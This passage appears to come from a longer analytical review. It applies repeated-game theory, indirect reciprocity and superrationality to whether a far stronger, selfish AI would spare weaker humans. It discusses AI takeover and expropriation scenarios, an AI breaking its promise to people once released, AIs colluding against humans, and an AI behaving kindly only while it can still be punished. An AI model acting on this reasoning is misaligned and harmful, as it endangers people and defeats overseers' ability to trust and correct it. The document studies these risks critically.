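Each figure comes from only five or ten runs, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the advantage of refusal is large. Refusal lets unconditional cooperators escape the defectors around them without retaliating. The cooperators survive long enough to acquire cooperative neighbours, while the defectors can exploit only each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat needed no extra power to displace the defectors in every run.

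These results are compatible with Colnaghi and colleagues' findings because being stronger has different effects in the two models. In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, a stronger player gets less back from its partner, which makes cooperation less attractive. In Majeski's simulations, extra points help a state survive without changing what it gains from cheating, and the ability to refuse protects it from cheats. Majeski also gave power only to states that were already cooperative, so the simulations show that power helps the cooperators who have it but don't test whether power makes a state cooperate.

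The right to leave could have the opposite effect if defectors had it. With the usual payoffs, a player who could cheat a new tit-for-tat partner in every round would earn 5 points a round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A player who can easily find another partner also has more power to extort its current one, because it loses little if that partner refuses.

### When one player can eliminate the other

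With every kind of power considered so far, the weaker player survives a defection and can respond to it. Elimination removes that possibility. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth r per round to the stronger player, compared with having no partner at all. The whole relationship is then worth

r/(1 − w).

If the stronger player can eliminate its partner and take what the partner owns, it does better by doing so whenever the seizure is worth more than continued cooperation, r/(1 − w). With r = 1, this threshold is 10 when w is 0.9, 20 when w is 0.95, and 100 when w is 0.99.

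The weaker player's strategy makes no difference to this comparison, because a player that is gone cannot retaliate, whether it used tit-for-tat, grim trigger or generous tit-for-tat. The weaker player is safer if it has more to offer in each round, if the relationship is likely to last longer, or if it owns less worth taking.

A partner with little to give is therefore especially vulnerable. In Colnaghi and colleagues' game with α at 0.5, cooperation is worth only 0.1 a round to the stronger player. If w is 0.95, the stronger player gains by eliminating the weaker one when it can seize something worth more than 2. Between equals, the threshold is 12. The relationship is worth 22 to the weaker player, but that gives the stronger player no reason to preserve it.

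A weaker player that can fight back has some protection. Suppose an attack reduces the stronger player's payoff by 6, has an even chance of winning a prize of 50, and ends cooperation whether or not it succeeds. The attack is then worth 25 − 6 = 19 on average, just less than the 20 that cooperation is worth when r is 1 and w is 0.95. If the attack were certain to succeed and still reduced the payoff by 6, it would be worth 44.

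The prospect of a long relationship protects the weaker player less if the seized property also keeps producing income. If the property yields y per round and is as likely to last as the relationship, the seizure is worth y/(1 − w). The stronger player then only has to compare y with r, and a higher w no longer favours cooperation. All these comparisons assume that no third party would punish the stronger player for the seizure.

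## Whether a far stronger agent has reason to cooperate with a weaker one

In Colnaghi and colleagues' model, cooperation declined as partners became more unequal. People formed their habits of reciprocity among others of roughly equal strength. An agent that can take whatever it wants, and that nobody nearby can punish, seems to have no selfish reason to cooperate. An AI might one day be far stronger than people, so several writers have looked for reasons why even a selfish AI, meaning one that gives no weight to people's welfare, would leave people alone.

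A weaker side's ability to retaliate depends on what it can destroy. In a discussion of Scott Alexander's short story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), a reader named Luke Perrin compares three cases in which one civilisation meets a stronger one. If attacking is so easy that the weaker side could ruin 99 per cent of the stronger side's star systems, the two bargain almost as equals. If the weaker side can ruin only its own systems, it can still ask for something in return for leaving them intact. If it can't destroy anything quickly, the stronger side takes everything. The arguments below are attempts to find a selfish reason for the stronger side to show restraint in this last case.

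### Kindness as insurance

One argument starts with a chain of civilisations, each stronger than the one before. Civilisation B discovers A, which is too weak to retaliate. If B treats A well, each gets 2. If B acts selfishly, B gets 3 and A gets 0. Later a still stronger civilisation, C, discovers B and faces the same choice, and after that D discovers C.

A civilisation in the middle of the chain gets a total of 3 if everyone is selfish (3 as the stronger party and 0 as the weaker) and 4 if everyone is kind (2 each time). Only the strongest civilisation, which is never the weaker party, does better when everyone is selfish.

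The proposed solution is that an agent should treat a weaker agent at least as well as that agent treated those weaker than itself. Suppose A is the weakest of three agents and C is the strongest. A had nobody to mistreat, so B should be kind to A. If B isn't, C may be selfish towards B. This is a form of indirect reciprocity, since C, rather than A, repays B for how it treated A.

Let p be the chance that B will later meet a stronger agent. If all stronger agents follow the rule, B expects 2 + 2p from kindness and 3 from selfishness. Kindness therefore pays if

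p > 1/2.

Punishment is unusually easy to sustain here because C gains 1 by punishing B, whereas altruistic punishers have to give something up. The difficulty is that C also gains from finding B guilty.

Universal selfishness is just as stable, as it is in many games where several norms can be stable. If C will be selfish whatever B did, B loses 1 by sparing A and gains nothing. Supporters of the rule expect agents to move to the better outcome once enough of them have adopted the rule. But if p is 0.8, B gains by following the rule only if more than 62.5 per cent of the stronger agents it might meet already do so. Agents that are kind to everyone don't count towards this figure, because they would spare B anyway.

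B also has to be patient, because it gives up 1 now for a reward that might arrive millions of years later. If it values that reward half as much as an immediate one, kindness breaks even only when a meeting is certain.

The argument looks stronger if an AI gives up little by being kind. Suppose that leaving people the Earth lowers the AI's payoff by 0.01 instead of 1, while being spared is still worth 2. Then p need only exceed 0.005. However, the rule entitles the AI only to treatment as good as the treatment it gave. If it left people one planet out of everything within its reach, a stronger agent could leave it equally little. That would still be valuable to an AI that mainly wants to survive. An AI that values every unit of resources equally would lose on average, because it would give up one unit for a less than certain chance of keeping one.

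### What the stronger agent has to find out

The calculation assumes that C knows how B treated A. If C misjudges one record in ten, a kind B is spared 90 per cent of the time and a selfish B 10 per cent, so kindness is worth 1.6 in a meeting instead of 2, and p has to exceed 0.625. If C misjudges one record in four, kindness is worth only 1, and B never gains by it.

B can also tamper with its record. If it eliminates A completely, there may be nobody left to say what happened, and C might never learn that A existed. A would survive as a witness if B only exploited it. The rule could therefore give a selfish agent a reason to eliminate a weaker one instead of exploiting it.

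C also has to know why B acted as it did. Suppose B mistreated A, and C punished B by taking 3. D then arrives and sees that C was harsh to a weaker civilisation. If D treats all harshness as an offence, C gains 1 by punishing B but loses 2 when it meets D, so it would do better to spare B whenever p is above 1/2. B would then have no reason to fear punishment from C. If D instead accepts any excuse, C can be selfish towards an innocent B and claim that it was punishing B.

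D therefore needs records that go back along the chain. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, the researchers supplied these records and nobody could falsify them, but a civilisation in D's position would have to reconstruct them from whatever C had not destroyed.

### An agent that knows it is the strongest

A civilisation that knows nobody stronger exists has a p of zero, so it takes 3. The second strongest can foresee that it will get 0 from the strongest whatever it does, so it also takes 3. The same reasoning applies to each weaker civilisation in turn, just as backward induction rules out cooperation in a game with a known last round.

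The strongest civilisation can lack a selfish reason to be kind even if it isn't certain that it is the strongest. Suppose there are five civilisations, and each can meet only the next stronger one. The first four have chances of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 of doing so, and the fifth has a 0.4 chance of meeting a sixth that nobody has seen. Kindness is worth at most 2.8 to the fifth, so it is selfish. If everyone knows all these figures, the fourth can predict that the fifth will be selfish, so it has no selfish reason to be kind either. The same reasoning applies to the third, the second and the first.

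Supporters reply that no agent could know its place in the chain. In Alexander's story, a newly built superintelligence reasons that the universe is billions of years old, so an older and stronger one almost certainly exists already. It simulates this "older brother" to negotiate its own surrender. The simulation points out that the real oldest superintelligence would have reasoned the same way when it woke up, and so doesn't believe that it is the oldest.

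If an agent knew only that it was one of n, with every rank equally likely, its chance of having a superior would be (n − 1)/n, which is above 1/2 for any n of three or more. But a real agent could look for others, and every region of space it found empty would be evidence that it was alone, or at least first. Nick Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* argues that human civilisation most likely exists within a "cosmic host", a set of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. These might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, a deity, or beings running our world as a simulation. A newcomer might be wise to respect their norms, but it would need to know what the norms were, and nothing guarantees that they protect the weak. Beings running a simulation could reward an AI for sparing people, but they could also reward it for pursuing its own goals well.

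If restraint slows an agent's growth, competition could remove cautious agents long before anything arrives to reward them. One critic illustrates this with a fable in which a dragon might someday punish lions that kill gazelles, though no lion has ever seen a dragon. Some lions may decide to believe in dragons and spare the gazelles, but the rest eat more and have more offspring. The reply is that sparing a small population might slow an expanding AI very little.

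An AI might want a pact with other AIs that could threaten it, but have no such reason to spare people who haven't built a rival yet. In the fable, the older brother's threat against any superintelligence that would have destroyed its creators is meant to supply that reason. A reader called Loquat objects that an AI considering this threat already exists, so nothing it does now can prevent its own creation. It would do better to make peace with existing AIs and stop new competitors from appearing, which is as bad for people as having no pact at all.

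### Cooperating because similar agents would

Another version of the argument does not require records. Douglas Hofstadter used the term superrationality for the idea that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar one because both are likely to reach the same decision. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this idea to agents that may never meet, including ones of very unequal power.

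His "donation ladder" has the same structure as the chain of civilisations. Participants stand in a long line without knowing their positions. Each can either give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who gave to them or see what anyone else chose. But if they all think alike, a participant who decides to give can infer that the person before them probably gave too.

Giving raises a participant's expected payoff if

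5 × (chance of receiving if I give − chance of receiving if I keep) > 2.

The previous person's chance of giving must be more than 0.4 higher when the participant gives than when the participant keeps. If the chances are 0.8 and 0.2, the difference is 0.6, which is worth $3. The participant's choice is only evidence of what a similar mind has chosen and doesn't cause anyone else to give, and many decision theorists deny that such evidence is a reason to act.

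Here too, the person at the head of the line has nobody to receive from, so they keep the $2 once they know their position. The second person can predict this and keeps the money too, and so on down the line, as before. Oesterheld suggests that agents could avoid this by committing to give before they learn their positions. He also thinks civilisations might hide their strength so that none finds out it is the strongest.

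How much protection this offers people depends on how closely a superintelligence's reasoning would resemble anyone else's, and on whether people are among those covered. Two agents could both accept superrationality and still decide differently about whom it covers, so accepting the idea isn't enough. Oesterheld argues that superrational agents can leave out anyone who doesn't cooperate on superrational grounds, since this exclusion never affects the agents who adopt it. Most people don't make decisions this way, so by his argument they could be left out.

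Some supporters expect superrational agents of every strength to form an alliance that protects all its members. They argue that a strong agent can't safely exclude everyone weaker than itself, because a stronger agent might exclude it in the same way. This argument works if power increases smoothly, with no obvious place for a cutoff. But there may be natural cutoffs, such as the ability to understand the bargain or to damage a star system. An alliance also takes resources to run, and its members might refuse to admit an agent that will always take more to protect than it contributes. Critics ask how the alliance would enforce its rules, given that its members could lie about their strength and their past.

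People could also offer to release an AI they still control in return for a share of what it later gains, but keeping that promise helps the AI only if people would have detected a false one and refused to release it. Suppose the AI must promise half of everything within its reach. Once released, it gets half if it keeps its word and everything if it doesn't. If people can't tell honest AIs from treacherous ones, they will release both or neither, so an AI does better to break its promise. People who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell the difference could probably build one that was kind without a deal.

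Those who hope an AI would leave people some resources in return for a possible reward answer that people could live well on far less than half. Even a millionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources would be enough, so a small chance of a reward might justify giving them up. A single star system is perhaps one part in 10²⁴ of what an AI could reach. Critics doubt that even a share this small would help, because a superintelligence might put the chance of a reward lower still. One in 10²⁴ is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 80 times in a row, and an agent that can study human brains in detail might be able to rule out a reward with that much confidence.

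However, the less an AI has to give up to cooperate with people, the less clear it is what people would get. An AI that wanted insurance could kill everyone and keep scans of their brains, in case it ever met aliens willing to trade for them.

*Time to think about ASI constitutions* describes letters that A. V. Turchin, James Miller and the essay's author wrote to a future superintelligence, arguing that benevolence is in the AI's own interest. The essay expresses doubt, though, that people can tell what those interests would be. Relying on such letters is also a problem because a superintelligence could probably work out good arguments unaided and would notice bad ones.

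### A simulation in which players can die

One informal simulation tests whether retaliation by third parties could restrain strong players. It modifies the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that a player's points also serve as its power and change the payoffs it faces. A player dies if its points fall to zero, and anyone who defects first against a player with a clean record is publicly labelled an aggressor.

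Three of the strategies differ in how they use power and the label. An Opportunist defects against weaker players and plays tit-for-tat with the rest. An Enforcer plays tit-for-tat but opens by defecting against aggressors. An Avenger plays grim trigger and also retaliates against aggressors that attacked somebody else.

Strategies that never attack first usually win if Avengers are present and the game lasts long enough. Without Avengers, a single Opportunist sometimes outlives everybody else. Enforcers aren't an adequate replacement, probably because they resume cooperation as soon as an aggressor cooperates, which lets the aggressor recover and attack someone weaker.

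By default, 60 of the 150 players never attack first. About 15 of these 60, or 25 per cent, survive to round 200, compared with less than 1 per cent of the aggressive players. When 50 Avengers face 50 Opportunists, about 25 Avengers survive and typically no Opportunists do. Peaceful players are thus more likely to survive when they make up a larger share of the population, though even in the second case half of the Avengers die.

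The result also holds when witnesses often blame the wrong player. In a later version, players who cooperate with each other become allies, and attacking one makes enemies of the others. Half of the time, witnesses mistake the victim of a first attack for the attacker. Opportunists then win slightly more often and fewer peaceful players survive, but the peaceful alliance still usually wins. Repeated aggression is hard to hide because, if each attack has an even chance of escaping blame, an Opportunist that attacks five times has only a 3 per cent chance of escaping it every time.

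These results show that collective revenge can protect the weak when the avengers together are stronger than any aggressor. They are much weaker evidence about an agent that could defeat every other player at once, because more accurate labels would not help anyone punish it. The simulation also assumes that the Avengers are willing to punish. They treat every attack on a stranger as their own concern, and because the strategies are fixed, none of them can become a second-order free rider.

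One critic asked why agents would judge one another by who attacked first, when they could use any other standard. The simulation's author answered that this standard greatly improves agents' chances of survival, so many of them should converge on it. That explains why a population would benefit from the standard, but not how agents with different values and different ideas of what counts as an attack would settle on it. The author also acknowledges that the model is simple and needs a fuller analysis.

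### Several strong agents at once

The third parties might be other AIs. *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* contrasts "AI monotheism", in which one AI improves itself until it holds all the power and everything depends on its values, with "AI polytheism", in which many AIs have similar power. In the second case, no AI could act without considering how the others would respond.

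Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what would restrain an AI that cares nothing for people but wants things they own or produce. He begins with people who can still punish theft, but will do so only if punishing costs them less than the theft does. If a theft costs them 5 and punishing it costs 3, the threat is credible and the AI trades instead. If the AI runs so much of the economy that punishing it would cost 8, it can expect people to put up with the theft, so the threat does not deter it.

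Thompson then removes people's ability to punish but lets them move to a rival AI. An AI that takes too much loses its producers, so competition limits what it takes. In his next case there are no rivals, but a patient AI still has an interest in keeping people productive. Suppose they make 10 units a year and need 4 to keep working. Taking everything yields 10 once, while taking 6 every year yields 12 after two years. In his last case, the AI has no long-term stake in people. They can then threaten to produce only what they need to live on, so the AI has to pay in advance for anything more.

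He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. The argument shows that power and indifference don't automatically lead to destruction. But people's welfare worsens at each step, and he calls the AI in the second-to-last case a rational autocrat.

Without sanctions, these protections also assume that people produce something the AI can't get more efficiently without them. If machines could make 10 units a year on the same land and needed only 1 for their own upkeep, replacing people would raise the AI's gain from 6 units a year to 9. Farmers had good reasons to look after working horses, but they kept far fewer once they had tractors. An AI far more capable than people is the sort of agent that might find a substitute for them.

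Rivalry between AIs has a different weakness, which is that the AIs might collude. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) observes that the checks in the US constitution work only because politicians have limited ability to collude. AIs might be better at colluding, especially if they could inspect one another's code. Suppose two AIs each take half of what the people under them produce. If both agree to take nine tenths, people can't escape the increase by moving from one to the other. The AIs may not even need an explicit agreement, as with the pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices high.

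A balance of power among AIs gives each one a reason to respect its rivals, but not necessarily anyone else. Colonial powers sometimes avoided fighting one another by agreeing on how to divide weaker peoples' land. Humans would be safer if some of the AIs wanted to protect them, or if attacking humans made an AI more dangerous to its rivals. Otherwise, the rivals might find it simplest to divide what they could take from humans.

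### How the strong have treated the weak

Optimists point out that people already live with enormous differences in power. The United States could do great harm to many small countries whose inhabitants matter little to most Americans, yet those countries survive. Individuals are often selfish, but the rich and powerful seldom kill the poor.

Critics answer that survival is a low standard. Slaveholders, dictators and husbands in strongly patriarchal societies have been beyond punishment by the people under them, and those people have often suffered terribly. The United States isn't a clear example of restraint without retaliation either, since occupying a country is expensive and trading with it is usually more profitable. When differences in military technology were larger, the stronger side often conquered and colonized the weaker one. The optimists' best response is that powerful people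 today are punished under laws and norms, which might bind AIs too. But this requires that somebody can still punish the AIs, or that the AIs have come to accept the norms for their own sake.

A second comparison is with how people treat other species. They cultivate bees because they need pollination, swim away from jellyfish, and ignore plankton. In most of these relationships people have not tried to wipe out the weaker species, and greater ability makes killing easier, but also cooperation and avoidance. On this view, we cannot predict from an AI's power alone whether it would cooperate with weaker agents, avoid them, or kill them.

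The inference from these cases is weak. Extinct species can't appear among them, and people have destroyed many rainforest species without hostility, simply because they wanted the land. Plankton are fairly safe from people's indifference because people rarely want their water for anything else. An AI that kept expanding would eventually want most of what people use. Avoiding a neighbour also takes continuing effort, whereas an agent has to eliminate it only once.

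### Caring about the weak

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* gives the example of cats, which get people to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. Cats can't punish people who refuse, and few owners expect a stronger species to reward them for looking after a cat. People do it largely because they are fond of cats.

The payoffs in the chain of civilisations show how much difference such concern makes. Suppose that B adds a share a of A's payoff to its own. Kindness is now worth 2 + 2a + 2p to B, where the last term is the insurance against stronger agents, and selfishness is still worth 3. B is therefore kind if

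a + p > 1/2.

An agent that gives a weaker one's welfare more than half the weight of its own has reason to be kind even if it fears no one. An agent with a weight of 0.4 needs only a chance above 0.1 of meeting a stronger agent that follows the rule. If being kind lowers the agent's payoff by 0.01 instead of 1, a weight above 0.005 is enough even with no chance of meeting a stronger agent. A little concern could therefore lead an AI to spare people when it loses little by doing so, although the AI might still take most of what they have.

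A civilisation that cooperates out of concern for the weak also still has reason to do so after discovering that nobody stronger exists, while one that cooperates only as insurance does not. But if the strongest civilisation is kind to everyone, including those that mistreated the weak, a selfish civilisation below it has no reason to change. Unconditional cooperators have the same weakness in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

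It is uncertain whether a far stronger agent's concern for a weaker one would last. Human concern for others developed among near equals who could punish selfishness, and it often seems to weaken in people who gain power over others. Developers might train an AI to care about people more reliably than that. But if they can test its kindness only while they can still punish it, an AI that cares and one that is merely cautious may behave the same way.
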